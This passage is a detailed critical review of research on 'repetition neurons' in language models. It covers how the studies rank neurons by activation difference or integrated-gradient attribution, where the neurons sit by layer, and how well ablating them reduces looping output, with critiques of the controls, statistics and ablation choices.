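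In LLaMA-2, the heads in the first attention layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which is how the model identifies it as the first. In a long run of identical tokens, almost every token a head can attend to is a copy of the current one. If ten other tokens come before the run and every token gets equal attention, the copies receive 75% of it after 30 repetitions and 99% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches that of the same token on its own. The sink neurons then respond to the copies as if each were the start of a text.

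When Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons' activations to zero, the very large values shrank both at the first token and in the repeated run. Holding one sink neuron in LLaMA-2 at its ordinary level prevented the failure in their examples and changed the model's score on each of five standard benchmarks by less than one point. The sink neurons therefore help cause the failure, even though copying text is not their normal function.

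Sink neurons probably account for little of Hiraoka and Inui's ranking. Yona and colleagues had to repeat a token between 450 times (in LLaMA-1-7B) and 4,000 times (in Llama-3-8B-Instruct) to produce a sink, and in LLaMA-2 some words, such as "dust", never produced one. A 30-token window holds at most 30 copies of a single token, and fewer copies of a longer phrase, which is what most loops repeat. The sink neurons are also in the first few layers. But their response grows gradually with the number of copies, so they could matter more in a study that measured activations far into a loop, especially if it used raw differences.

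The disturbed sink mechanism also makes a model stop repeating, which is the opposite of what the name "repetition neuron" suggests. In one example, Yona and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the word "as" 50 times, and the model went on to explain the first steps of 3D printing. A neuron whose activation rises throughout a run of copies may therefore help to end the run.

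## Ranking neurons by their contribution to the repeated text

A high Δ shows that a neuron is more active after the onset, but not that it makes the repeated phrase more probable. Wang, Li and colleagues instead ranked neurons by attribution score, which estimates how much each neuron adds to the phrase's probability. Their main model, LLaMA2-7B, has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total.

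### Integrated gradients

The score comes from Dai and colleagues, who based it on a general technique called integrated gradients. Let $\bar a$ be a neuron's real activation on some text, and let $f(a)$ be the probability of a chosen output when the neuron's activation is $a$ instead. The gradient $f'(a)$ is the rate at which that probability changes as $a$ changes. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 f'(\alpha \bar a)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} f'\!\left(\frac{k}{20}\,\bar a\right).$$

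The method raises the activation from zero to its real value in 20 steps, measures at each step how much a small further increase would change the probability, and adds up the results.

The steps matter because a neuron's effect can level off. Suppose $\bar a = 2$ and $f(a) = 0.30 + 0.20a - 0.05a^2$. The probability rises from 0.30 at $a = 0$ to 0.50 at the real activation, $a = 2$, but the gradient there is zero, which on its own would suggest that the neuron has no effect. The 20-step sum gives 0.19, close to the true difference of 0.20.

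For a single neuron, the integral equals exactly $f(\bar a) - f(0)$, the drop in probability from ablating that neuron alone. Gradients are still useful because one calculation gives them for many neurons at once, but this only helps if researchers scale those neurons together. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts, to score BERT's 36,864 neurons. Scaling each neuron separately would have taken about 6.6 million gradient calculations, so they almost certainly scaled them in groups. A neuron's score is then only an estimate of its own effect, because the other neurons in its group are changing too.

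The score avoids Δ's scale problem because it depends on the neuron's effect on the output. It also accounts for the second factor, $b_i$, in gated models such as LLaMA2.

For Gemma 4, Lazaridis and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient at the activation's actual value, with no intermediate steps. This product would be zero in the example above. They used the ranking only to propose candidates, which they then tested by editing the model's weights and generating complete outputs.

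### Separating repetition from the phrase itself

A neuron that helps produce the word "minister" will get a high score whenever the repeated phrase contains "minister", whether or not it has anything to do with repetition. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore calculated two scores for each neuron. The repetition score measures its contribution to the phrase the second time, when the first copy is already in the text. The comparison score measures its contribution to the same phrase the first time. The procedure is:

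1. Have the model translate sentences from the 2022 test set of WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, and collect the outputs that loop. An output counts if it reaches the limit of 400 tokens and a string repeats until the end.
2. Average each neuron's repetition score over these outputs, and do the same for its comparison score.
3. List the 300 neurons with the highest repetition scores and the 300 with the highest comparison scores.
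4. Drop every neuron that is on both lists.
5. Of those left on the repetition list, keep the five with the highest repetition scores.

This contrast uses the same words on both sides for phrases of any length, whereas Δ, with its fixed 30-token window, often compares different words. The repetition score also includes the step at which the model starts the second copy, which Δ counts as normal text.

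The cut-off at 300 is crude, though. A neuron ranked second for repetition is kept if it ranks 301st on the comparison list but excluded if it ranks 299th. Subtracting one score from the other would avoid this.

In a second version, Wang, Li and colleagues made a separate list for each translation direction and kept only the neurons that appeared on every list. They reasoned that neurons responsible for looping should not depend on the language. Their appendix lists five shared neurons, although they assume 31 when calculating how much computation is needed. Dai and colleagues had used a similar filter, keeping neurons that scored highly on many differently worded prompts for the same fact.

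The paper describes these neurons as shared by all four directions, but the German-to-English training outputs contained no loops, so at most three directions can have a list. Three random lists of 300 would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But the shared neurons may not be specific to repetition, since neurons that matter for translation in general would also appear on several lists. Removing the neurons on the comparison list should exclude many of these general neurons.

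### Results of ablating the neurons

Wang, Li and colleagues set the selected activations to zero and translated the 2023 WMT test set, with one worked example in each prompt. The table gives the results for the shared neurons. The counts of looping outputs are the reported ratios multiplied by the test set sizes, so they may be off by one.

| Direction | Outputs | Looping before | Looping after | Reported fall | Change in BLEU |
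|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3,342 | 47 | 34 | 27.66% | +0.35% |
| German to English | 2,745 | 5 | 3 | 38.89% | +0.74% |
| English to Chinese | 12,444 | 182 | 147 | 19.18% | −0.23% |
| Chinese to English | 11,856 | 42 | 31 | 25.71% | +0.51% |

Across more than 30,000 test outputs, about 61 of 276 loops disappeared. The largest percentage, for German to English, is based on two outputs.

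The neurons found in one direction alone were less effective. From Chinese to English, they reduced the repetition ratio by 8.57%, from 42 looping outputs to 38. From English to Chinese, they reduced it by 4.11%, from 182 to 174. From English to German, both sets of neurons reduced it by 27.66%. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that taking the intersection filters out neurons that have little to do with the error.

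Even these counts overstate the evidence, because the test sets contain each source sentence five or six times, with a different worked example each time. The 42 Chinese-to-English loops could come from as few as seven sentences, and the five German-to-English loops from one.

The paper's main table reports the 38.89% fall for German-to-English, but the appendix leaves the same entry blank because there were no training loops from which to select neurons. The gain in BLEU is also too large to come from two repaired outputs, since leaving out every looping output would raise the score only from 36.54 to 36.71, about 0.5%.

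The paper reports no random control for the repetition neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the number of loops varies under any small intervention. It does report one for attention heads, in experiments on translations that come out in the wrong language. The closest substitute for the missing control is an experiment in which Wang, Li and colleagues doubled the activations of five neurons chosen for their contribution to correct translation. Loops rose from 47 to 49 from English to German and by about ten from English to Chinese, and did not change from Chinese to English. Given these results, falls of four and eight loops are weak evidence of an effect. The falls of 13 and 35 with the shared neurons are more convincing, but five random neurons would have been a better comparison.

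The shared neurons evidently also work with prompts other than the one used to find them. Wang, Li and colleagues tried five different wordings of the English-to-Chinese request, and the repetition ratio fell by between 47.00% and 60.75%. With one wording, the number of looping outputs dropped from about 158 to 62. Oddly, the effect was more than twice as large as with the original prompt, and the paper doesn't explain why.

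BLEU changed by less than 1% in every translation direction. (The −0.23% for English to Chinese seems to be a mistake, because the appendix gives that figure for COMET, another quality score, and +0.01% for BLEU.) The test sets contained so few loops that repairing some of them could hardly raise the average, so the stable scores mainly show that ablation did not damage ordinary translations.

Ablating the shared neurons was the only method reported to reduce loops in all four translation directions. Three standard ways of improving translation, full fine-tuning, LoRA and adding more worked examples, each reduced loops in some directions but not in others. LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, removed 74.47% of the loops from English to German but increased them by 5.71% from Chinese to English. It also lowered BLEU by 9.47% from German to English.

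The appendix also compares the model's accuracy before and after ablation on five general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | Shared neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many school and professional subjects) | 45.93% | 46.13% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.97% | 38.98% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 18.60% | 18.62% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 32.67% | 32.54% |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.59% | 56.59% |

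None of the scores changed by more than 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the model kept its knowledge. The tests are multiple-choice, so they would not detect damage to longer writing.

Wang, Li and colleagues call the extra running time marginal, although the time per token rose 22%, from 0.036 to 0.044 seconds. Most of this increase is avoidable, because setting a neuron's output vector to zero in the stored weights has the same effect as ablating it and adds no work during generation.

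They also tried selecting neurons separately for each looping output. When they calculated the score for the whole repeated phrase, the number of loops fell by 0% to 35.29%, depending on the direction. When they used only the first repeated token, it fell by 33.33% to 64.71%. They conclude that the method is better at changing a single token than a longer passage, and that changing one repeated token is often enough to prevent the loop.

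Even when neurons were chosen for each individual case, at least a third of the loops remained. The translations also stayed poor. For English to Chinese, the BLEU score of the outputs that had originally looped rose from 2.08 to about 5.9, while outputs without errors scored 29.47. Some of that gap comes from the outputs that were still looping.

### Activation difference or attribution score?

Hiraoka and Inui argue that their method is simpler and controls repetition about as well, which would make it a good alternative for large models. It does require less computation. Calculating Δ takes one forward pass per text. An attribution score with 20 steps takes at least 40 gradient calculations per text, 20 for the repetition score and 20 for the comparison score, and more if the neurons are scaled one layer at a time.

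The claim that the outcomes are similar is harder to support, because the two studies used different models, kinds of text and definitions of a loop. Hiraoka and Inui achieved a reduction of about 25% by ablating hundreds of neurons, which is close to the falls in the translation study, but similar reductions do not mean that the same neurons are responsible.

Wang, Li and colleagues select five neurons, or 0.0014% of the model's neurons, from intermediate lists of 300. Hiraoka and Inui also misdescribe the size of this intervention, writing that it selected "only the top 300 neurons" and that this may be too few for larger models. If five well-chosen neurons have roughly the same effect as hundreds with a high Δ, many of those hundreds may contribute very little. Establishing this would require testing both rankings on the same model and the same loops.

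The two scores can disagree in either direction. A neuron with a high Δ may have little effect on the next token. A neuron that is equally active in both copies has a Δ of zero, but it may contribute more to the second copy because activations elsewhere in the model have changed.

Studies of other tasks generally favour scores that use gradients or measure the effect on the output. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compares eight methods on Llama-7B and GPT2-large and finds the size of the activation alone unhelpful, since a very active neuron may be supporting a competing token. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores for finding groups of neurons that affect a model's predictions. The three scores that used activation without gradients all did substantially worse than every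 score that used gradients, even though one of the three corrected for scale by weighting the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector.

Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest why. When they ranked neurons by activation, two facts of unrelated kinds shared an average of 1.92 of their roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 when they ranked by attribution score. Ranking by activation had largely found neurons that are active whatever the sentence is about. Δ should remove many of these by subtracting the activation before the onset, but none of these studies tested such a difference.

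Nobody appears to have measured how much the two rankings of repetition neurons overlap, though such comparisons are feasible. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) compares the sets of neurons that different attribution methods identify as important for other tasks, and finds that one method's set contains most of the neurons in another's.

Wang, Li and colleagues published the positions of their five shared neurons, so a first check for repetition would be easy. Someone could calculate Δ for every neuron in LLaMA2-7B and see where those five rank. The top 0.5% would hold about 1,760 neurons, and by chance it would include an average of 0.025 of the five. Finding even two there would be strong evidence that the methods partly agree.

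## Finding which layers the neurons sit in

Hiraoka and Inui next looked at which layers contain the neurons with the highest Δ. If these neurons cluster at a particular depth, that is a clue to what they do, because a neuron in an early layer can influence all the layers after it, whereas one in the last layer can change only the scores of the next token.

### Counting neurons layer by layer

To make a layer profile, Hiraoka and Inui take the 0.5% of a model's neurons with the highest Δ, count how many belong to each layer, and plot the counts against relative depth. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, so layer 9 of 18 in Gemma-2B and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B both sit at 0.5. If depth made no difference, each layer would contribute about 0.5% of its own neurons:

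| Model | Layers | Neurons counted | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 1,475 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 1,638 | 51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 1,147 | 41 |
| LLM-jp-3-1.8B | 24 | 860 | 36 |

In all four models, the last layer contains more repetition neurons than any other, and there is a smaller peak in the middle layers. This pattern appears in the Japanese model as well as the English ones, although in the larger Gemma-7B the neurons are mainly in the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui plot the distribution across layers but don't publish the counts.

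Doan and colleagues plot the same kind of profile for LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, again without a table of counts. They use fixed numbers of neurons (the top 250, 500, 1,000 and 1,250) instead of a percentage. They describe the neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B as concentrated in the deeper layers, but don't comment on the plots for the other two models.

The different cut-offs make it hard to compare the two sets of profiles. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.5% of the neurons would be about 2,294, while the largest group that Doan and colleagues plot is 0.27%. If the neurons in a middle peak have moderately high scores and those in the last layer very high ones, a stricter cut-off will shrink or remove the middle peak.

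Doan and colleagues also argue that the concentration of repetition neurons in the upper layers implies a stronger influence on the model's predictions, because those layers feed directly into the output. But the number of these neurons in a layer doesn't measure their influence. In the translation study, ablating just five neurons reduced loops, so a layer with few high-ranking neurons could still matter a lot.

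### Could larger activations explain the peaks?

Because Δ is a raw difference, it tends to be larger for neurons with large activations. If activations are larger in the last layer than elsewhere, more neurons there will pass the cut-off, whether or not they are related to repetition. A cut-off at 0.5% selects only extreme values, so even a modest difference in scale between layers can greatly change how many neurons each layer contributes.

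Suppose that the scores in every layer of Gemma-2B follow a normal distribution around zero and that no neuron responds to repetition. The spread is the same in 16 of the layers, 20% larger in one middle layer, and twice as large in the last layer. The top 0.5% would then be distributed as follows:

| Layer | Spread of Δ | Neurons in the top 0.5% | The same after dividing Δ by the layer's spread |
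|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 16 ordinary layers | 1.0 | 20 | 82 |
| One middle layer | 1.2 | 94 | 82 |
| Last layer | 2.0 | 1,061 | 82 |

Differences in scale alone produce a large peak in the last layer and a smaller one in the middle. Real scores probably include more extreme outliers than a normal distribution, which would weaken the effect without removing it. Neither Hiraoka and Inui nor Doan and colleagues report how large activations are in each layer, so how much scale contributes to the real profiles is unknown. The profile of Gemma-2B stayed much the same with more or fewer texts, but this doesn't rule out an effect of scale, because a difference in scale would appear however many texts were used.

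The easiest check is to also count how many of the neurons with the lowest Δ are in each layer. If scale alone creates the peaks, the 0.5% of neurons whose activation falls most should be in much the same layers as the 0.5% whose activation rises most. If the last layer has many neurons that rise and few that fall, scale is not the whole explanation. Hiraoka and Inui already have every neuron's score, so this would require no new measurements. Another check is to compute the profile from loop-free texts with false onsets and see whether the same peaks appear.

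A third option is to rank neurons within each layer. Taking the top 0.5% of every layer makes the profile flat, so it cannot show where repetition neurons are most common, but researchers could ablate these equal-sized groups one layer at a time and compare the effects. If each score is instead divided by the spread in its layer, as in the last column of the table, the counts can still differ when some layers have more outliers. However, this lowers the count for a layer in which many neurons respond to repetition, because their responses widen the spread. Dividing each neuron's Δ by its own spread across texts avoids this problem.

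*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* compares layers using the correlation between each neuron's activation and repetition, so the comparison doesn't depend on activation scale. In ProtGPT2, every layer has a narrow distribution of correlations with a single peak. In ESM3, the distributions are wider, and in several layers the neurons split into two groups, with activation rising in one group and falling in the other as repetition increases. Depth can therefore make a difference regardless of scale, at least in one protein model.

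Lazaridis and colleagues tested the role of depth more directly by switching off the whole attention block or the whole MLP block of one layer at a time and measuring how the probability of the next token in the loop changed. In the 30-layer Gemma 4 26B, switching off the MLP block in either of the last two layers greatly lowered that probability. Lazaridis and colleagues attribute this to the work those layers do to write out a token in any text. If they are right, a concentration of high-Δ neurons in the last layer may also be weak evidence of a role specific to repetition.

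In the four Gemma 4 models, the edits selected for reducing loops were between 29% and 73% of the way through the model, and none was in the last layer. This is only weak evidence against the last layer, because the search was not exhaustive. The strongest layer also varied. In six looping outputs from E4B and six from 31B, it never matched the layer chosen for editing.

### The detect-then-copy hypothesis

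Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the two peaks correspond to two types of neuron, with those in the middle layers detecting that the text is repeating and those in the last layer making the model copy what came before. As support, they cite earlier work that found task-specific neurons mostly in higher layers and information about the current task in middle layers. But they infer the two roles from the neurons' positions and list the functional difference between the groups as an open question.

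The model's structure makes part of this plausible. After the last MLP block, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores. A neuron in that block can therefore affect the output but not any other neuron at the same step.

It is less clear how such a neuron could copy. Its output vector $v_i$ is the same for every input, so it always pushes the token scores in the same direction, or in the opposite direction when the gate of a gated model is negative. A neuron that favours "driveway" can help continue the loop about the house but not the one about basil, so its Δ averaged over 1,000 texts with different phrases would usually be low. The highest-ranked neurons in the last layer are therefore more likely to do something general, such as raising the probability of whichever token already scores highest. The information about which token comes next in the copy would have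 to come from elsewhere, most likely attention heads.

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare the token positions at which the two groups of neurons become active, since the layers always run in order at each token. If the middle neurons' activations rise during the first few tokens of the second copy and the last-layer neurons' activations rise only several tokens later, this would fit detection followed by copying. A simultaneous rise wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a signal can travel from the middle to the last layer within a single step. Hiraoka and Inui's plot of activations over time shows only the top four neurons in Gemma-2B and does not compare the two depths.

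Ablation gives a stronger test, if researchers ablate one group and record the other:

1. Feed the model a fixed looping text, so that the intervention can't change the words.
2. Record the activations of the last-layer repetition neurons before and after the onset.
3. Set the middle-layer repetition neurons to zero and record the last-layer neurons again.
4. Repeat step 3 with an equal number of random neurons from the same middle layers.

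If the middle neurons supply the signal, the last-layer neurons' activations should rise much less in step 3 than in steps 2 and 4. If they rise just as much, the two groups work independently. The reverse experiment would be pointless because, with fixed text, ablating neurons in the last layer cannot affect the middle layers.

None of the studies reports either test. Doan and colleagues ablated neurons at different depths, but they measured only the model's outputs. They say their result goes against the two-peak hypothesis, because late neurons mattered most for recognising patterns in a prompt. In their conclusion, however, they still call the middle neurons detectors and the last ones replicators. They acknowledge that these labels are based on ablation alone and that tracing activations would help to confirm them.

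The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) nonetheless presents this hypothesis as a finding, saying that Hiraoka and Inui's analysis revealed the division between detecting and copying neurons.

Some evidence also suggests that models detect repetition before the middle layers. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) examines the vectors that pass from layer to layer, mainly in models that take images as well as text. Repetition left recognisable traces in the early layers, and suppressing those traces there substantially reduced the repetition. Text-only models showed corresponding early changes. In the protein model ESM3, classifiers trained on each layer to recognise repetition improved quickly over the early layers, got worse in the middle and improved again near the output.

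Neither result rules out detector neurons in the middle layers, since a vector can contain information that no single neuron responds to strongly. But if the information is available early, detection probably begins before the middle peak.

### Where the attention heads sit

MLP neurons receive information about earlier text only through attention, so Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers of the repetition neurons with those of two kinds of attention head, using the looping texts from their three English models. They illustrate the two kinds with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", where the next token should be "c". At the final "e", an induction head attends to earlier copies of "c", while a "self-finding" head attends to earlier copies of "e".

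They count a head as one of these types if its total attention to the target tokens, from the second copy onward, exceeds 0.5. For example, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two earlier copies of "c" qualifies as an induction head, because the total is 0.6.

The two kinds of head may contribute different information. Attention to an earlier "e" can help detect repetition by indicating that the current token has occurred before, while attention to the "c" after it supplies the token to copy.

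In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads peak in two of the same layers, and self-finding heads also peak in one of these. Hiraoka and Inui take this to suggest that some repetition neurons respond to both kinds of head. However, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18, and repetition neurons are most common in layer 18.

In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the distribution of repetition neurons across layers does not closely match that of induction heads. Some peaks of repetition neurons in early layers coincide with peaks of self-finding heads, so Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons respond to these heads in early layers and take on other roles in later ones. The early peaks also make both models' profiles more complicated than one peak in the middle layers and one at the end.

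Comparing the layers where induction heads and repetition neurons peak is a weak test of whether the heads activate the neurons. In Gemma-2B, each attention block passes its output to the MLP block in its own layer and to all later layers. An induction head in layer 14 could therefore activate a neuron in layer 14 or in layer 18, so the gap between the two peaks is no evidence against a connection. A head and a neuron in the same layer may also be unconnected. The comparison could rule out a connection only if the neurons were in earlier layers than all the relevant heads.

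Doan and colleagues instead located induction heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B by feeding the model random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times. They averaged the attention scores over five such draws and kept the top 3% of heads. That is 31 heads in 32 layers, an average of about one per layer, so two or three heads in the same layer are enough to make a peak.

Their description of the score is also inconsistent. In one sentence, they say it measures each token's attention to the token that followed its previous occurrence, which is how induction heads are usually defined. In another, they say it measures attention to the previous occurrence itself, which would select self-finding heads.

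Mahaut and Franzon found that prompted and natural loops relied on partly different attention heads, and random sequences repeated in a prompt are more like the prompted loops. The heads that Doan and colleagues found may therefore not be the ones that activate repetition neurons when a model falls into a loop by itself.

From their ablation results, they propose that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate repetition neurons, which make the output repeat. Hiraoka and Inui instead attribute detection to neurons in the middle layers. Both could be right if those neurons pass on the heads' output. One could test whether the neurons in either peak depend on the induction heads by ablating the heads while the model reads a fixed looping text and recording the neurons' activations.

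## Switching the neurons off and counting the loops that remain

A neuron's Δ and layer cannot show whether it helps cause loops. To test this, Hiraoka and Inui switch off the highest-ranked neurons while a model generates text and count the texts that still loop.

### The experiment and its result

For each of their four models, the steps are:

1. Collect 100 new looping texts in the same way as the 1,000 texts behind the ranking.
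2. Keep each text up to the onset and let the model write the rest again with greedy decoding, this time with the activations of the top $K$ neurons set to zero.
3. Count the texts that still contain a loop.
4. Do the same with $K$ randomly chosen neurons.
5. Repeat for different values of $K$.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so without ablation the model would write the same loops again. The count therefore starts at 100 out of 100, and any text that stops looping does so because of the ablation. The ablation already applies to the step that produces the onset token, although that step counts as normal text in Δ.

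Ablating the repetition neurons reduced the number of looping texts by at most 25%. With the best settings for calculating Δ, the largest reduction in Gemma-2B rose to 35%. Ablating random neurons removed fewer loops. Hiraoka and Inui plot this control as a curve but don't give the figures, and they don't state how many neurons they ablated to get the 25% reduction. In their tests on Gemma-2B, ablating more neurons generally removed more loops, so the largest reduction also depends on how many they tried. The effect was smaller in the larger Gemma-7B.

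### The driveway example

One text that stopped looping was Gemma-2B's list about a home, which originally got stuck on "The driveway?". Hiraoka and Inui ablated the top 600 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. After the first "The driveway?", the model dropped the list and wrote a sentence beginning "If you're like most of us", then discussed what people like and dislike about their homes. The new text is grammatical, though it uses the phrase "a million and one things" in two consecutive sentences.

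Hiraoka and Inui infer that some of the neurons make the model copy the template of the list (a short question starting with "The") and others make it copy the word "driveway". The example can't separate these roles because all 600 neurons were switched off together, but ablating them in smaller groups might. With only the word-copying neurons off, the model should continue the list with a new item, such as "The garden?".

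The example also shows that changing a single token can end a loop. The two versions diverge where the ablated model writes "If" instead of "The". A shift of one percentage point would be enough to change the whole continuation if "The" had a probability of 31% and "If" 30%. If the probabilities were 90% and 2%, the neurons would need to have a large effect. Hiraoka and Inui don't report the actual probabilities.

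The experiment starts the ablation at the onset of repetition, when a small change is most likely to break the loop. The text then contains only one copy of the phrase, and Xu and colleagues found that further copies almost always make the next one more probable. Starting the ablation at the fifth copy would be a harder test.

### Do these neurons cause 30% of loops?

Hiraoka and Inui conclude from the reductions of 25% and 35% that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. They list the cause of the other 70% as an open question.

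The figures are imprecise because they are based on 100 texts. If 25 of 100 texts stop looping, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 34%, and if 35 stop, it is about 26% to 45%. Both results are also maxima. The 25% is the highest value across four models and several values of $K$, so a typical reduction was smaller.

The 35% is also inflated, because it is the best result of a search that apparently used the same texts for choosing and measuring. Hiraoka and Inui tried 12 sizes for the set of ranking texts and 10 window lengths, changing one at a time, for a total of 21 combinations. If every combination really removed 25% of loops and was tested on its own sample of 100 texts, the best result would still reach about 33% by chance. Testing them all on the same texts reduces this inflation, because the combinations then share most of their random error. Some of the gain is probably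 real, since the same window lengths also worked best for amplification. Choosing the window on half of the texts and measuring the reduction on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

The 30% figure is also not adjusted for the random control. Suppose ablating the repetition neurons stops the loop in 25 texts and ablating random neurons stops it in 10, so the effect specific to the repetition neurons is 15 texts. The uncertainty in that difference depends on how much the two groups of texts overlap. Its 95% interval is about 8 to 22 texts if the 10 are all among the 25, and about 4 to 26 if the groups don't overlap. A list of the texts that each ablation changed would show the overlap, which the two curves of totals do not.

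Random controls can have large effects. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025), a study of how models handle English grammar, the control accounted for most of the result. Replacing the activations of the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

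Even an exact count of the texts that stop looping after ablation would show only how often the neurons were decisive, not how much they contributed to the loops. Suppose ablation lowers the probability of the token that continues a loop from 95% to 70% in one text, and from 40% to 35% in another, where the closest rival is at 38%. The neurons contributed more in the first text, but only the second stops looping. Whether their contribution is decisive depends on everything else that supports the loop. Hiraoka and Inui state in their introduction that ablation lowers the probabilities of repeated tokens, but the experiment they refer to counts texts. Measuring those probabilities on a fixed looping text would show contributions too small to end a loop.

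Shares defined by ablation don't have to add up to 100% either. If every loop needed both a certain attention head and a certain group of neurons, removing either one would stop every loop, so each would seem to cause 100% of them. Doan and colleagues ran the same kind of recount on 100 looping texts from LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that ablating the top 3% of induction heads also sharply reduced the number of loops. Neuron ablation might stop some of those same loops, so the shares for other causes don't have to total the missing 70%.

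### The cost to ordinary text

To check that the ablated models still work, Hiraoka and Inui measured perplexity on the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the three English models, ablating repetition neurons raised perplexity by an amount they call relatively moderate. Ablating random neurons raised it less. They plot these results without printing the values. (The Japanese model fared much worse, but on English text.)

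They judge the increase acceptable because GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a perplexity of 18.34 on the same articles. This is a weak standard, because the ablated model should be compared with the same model before ablation. Perplexities of different models are also hard to compare when the models divide text into tokens differently. For example, a perplexity of 10 per token, at 1.3 tokens per word, corresponds to about 20 per word.

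Removing repetition neurons damages the prediction of ordinary articles more than removing the same number of random neurons. This is evidence against Hiraoka and Inui's conclusion that repetition neurons have no significant effect on normal text. The difference may arise because Δ tends to select neurons with large activations, whereas many random neurons are hardly active.

The extra damage may also break some loops, so random neurons that cause equal damage would make a fairer control in the loop experiment.

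In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a control of this kind for three attention heads in GPT-2-small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the model. For repetition neurons, one could draw random sets of neurons from the same layers, keep those whose ablation raises WikiText-2 perplexity as much as ablating the repetition neurons does, and recount the loops.

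Several random sets would be better than one. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.99% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82. With so much variation, a single random set could show either no effect or a fairly large one. Hiraoka and Inui don't report how many random sets they used for their curves.

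Perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't test how well the ablated model continues from its own output. Hiraoka and Inui offer only the driveway text as evidence of that. Having people read all the continuations that stopped looping, without knowing which neurons were off, would show how many make sense.

### Zero or another value

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, such as zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a set of texts, resample ablation uses its activation on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

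*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, for attention heads, zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In a repetition neuron, the activity related to repetition is the rise in activation when the loop begins. Zeroing the neuron also removes whatever it was already doing before the loop.

The three invented neurons from the discussion of Δ show how far zero can go beyond undoing the rise:

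| Neuron | Mean before | Mean after | Rise | Removed by zeroing | Removed ÷ rise | Dose λ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 15 | −29 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | −2 |
| C | 1.95 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 40 | −79 |

The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They compare a neuron's activation on two matched inputs. If it is $a$ on the input under study and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

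$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and −1 gives it the value from the partner input. In the table, $a$ is the mean after the onset and $a'$ is the mean before it. Zeroing neuron B gives a dose of −2, a little past its normal level. Zeroing neuron A gives a dose of −29, far outside its range around the onset. So an experiment that zeroes both neurons gives them very different doses without anyone choosing them.

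Ahmad and colleagues found that the effects of changing a neuron varied linearly between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. They studied only one task, in which models judge statements true or false at a single token, so the pattern may not hold for open-ended writing. Still, a better-matched experiment for loops might be to hold each repetition neuron at its mean activation from before the onset, which would give every neuron a dose of about −1 and remove only the rise. None of the three main studies of repetition neurons reports doing this. Doan and colleagues name zeroing as a limitation of their work, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest trying gradual changes in activation.

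In other settings, the choice of ablation method usually changes the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero ablation of the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K lowered the score by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing the top 0.1% of neurons for one kind of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct always hurt that kind of task most, whether by zero, mean or counterfactual ablation.

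The grammar study also compared the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation. The losses were closely correlated in Llama and four other models (0.988 to 0.999), but less so in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541). The models with close agreement had average activations very near zero, so the two methods did almost the same thing. Repetition neurons are less likely to have averages near zero, because a high Δ goes with a high activation after the onset.

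Mean ablation also has problems. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that it gave more variable results than zero ablation in models that score the quality of other models' answers. In an early trial for *Thinking Sparks!*, it barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Studies of loops must also choose which text to average over, since a mean over looping text would leave most of the repetition signal in place.

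### When to start and what counts as cured

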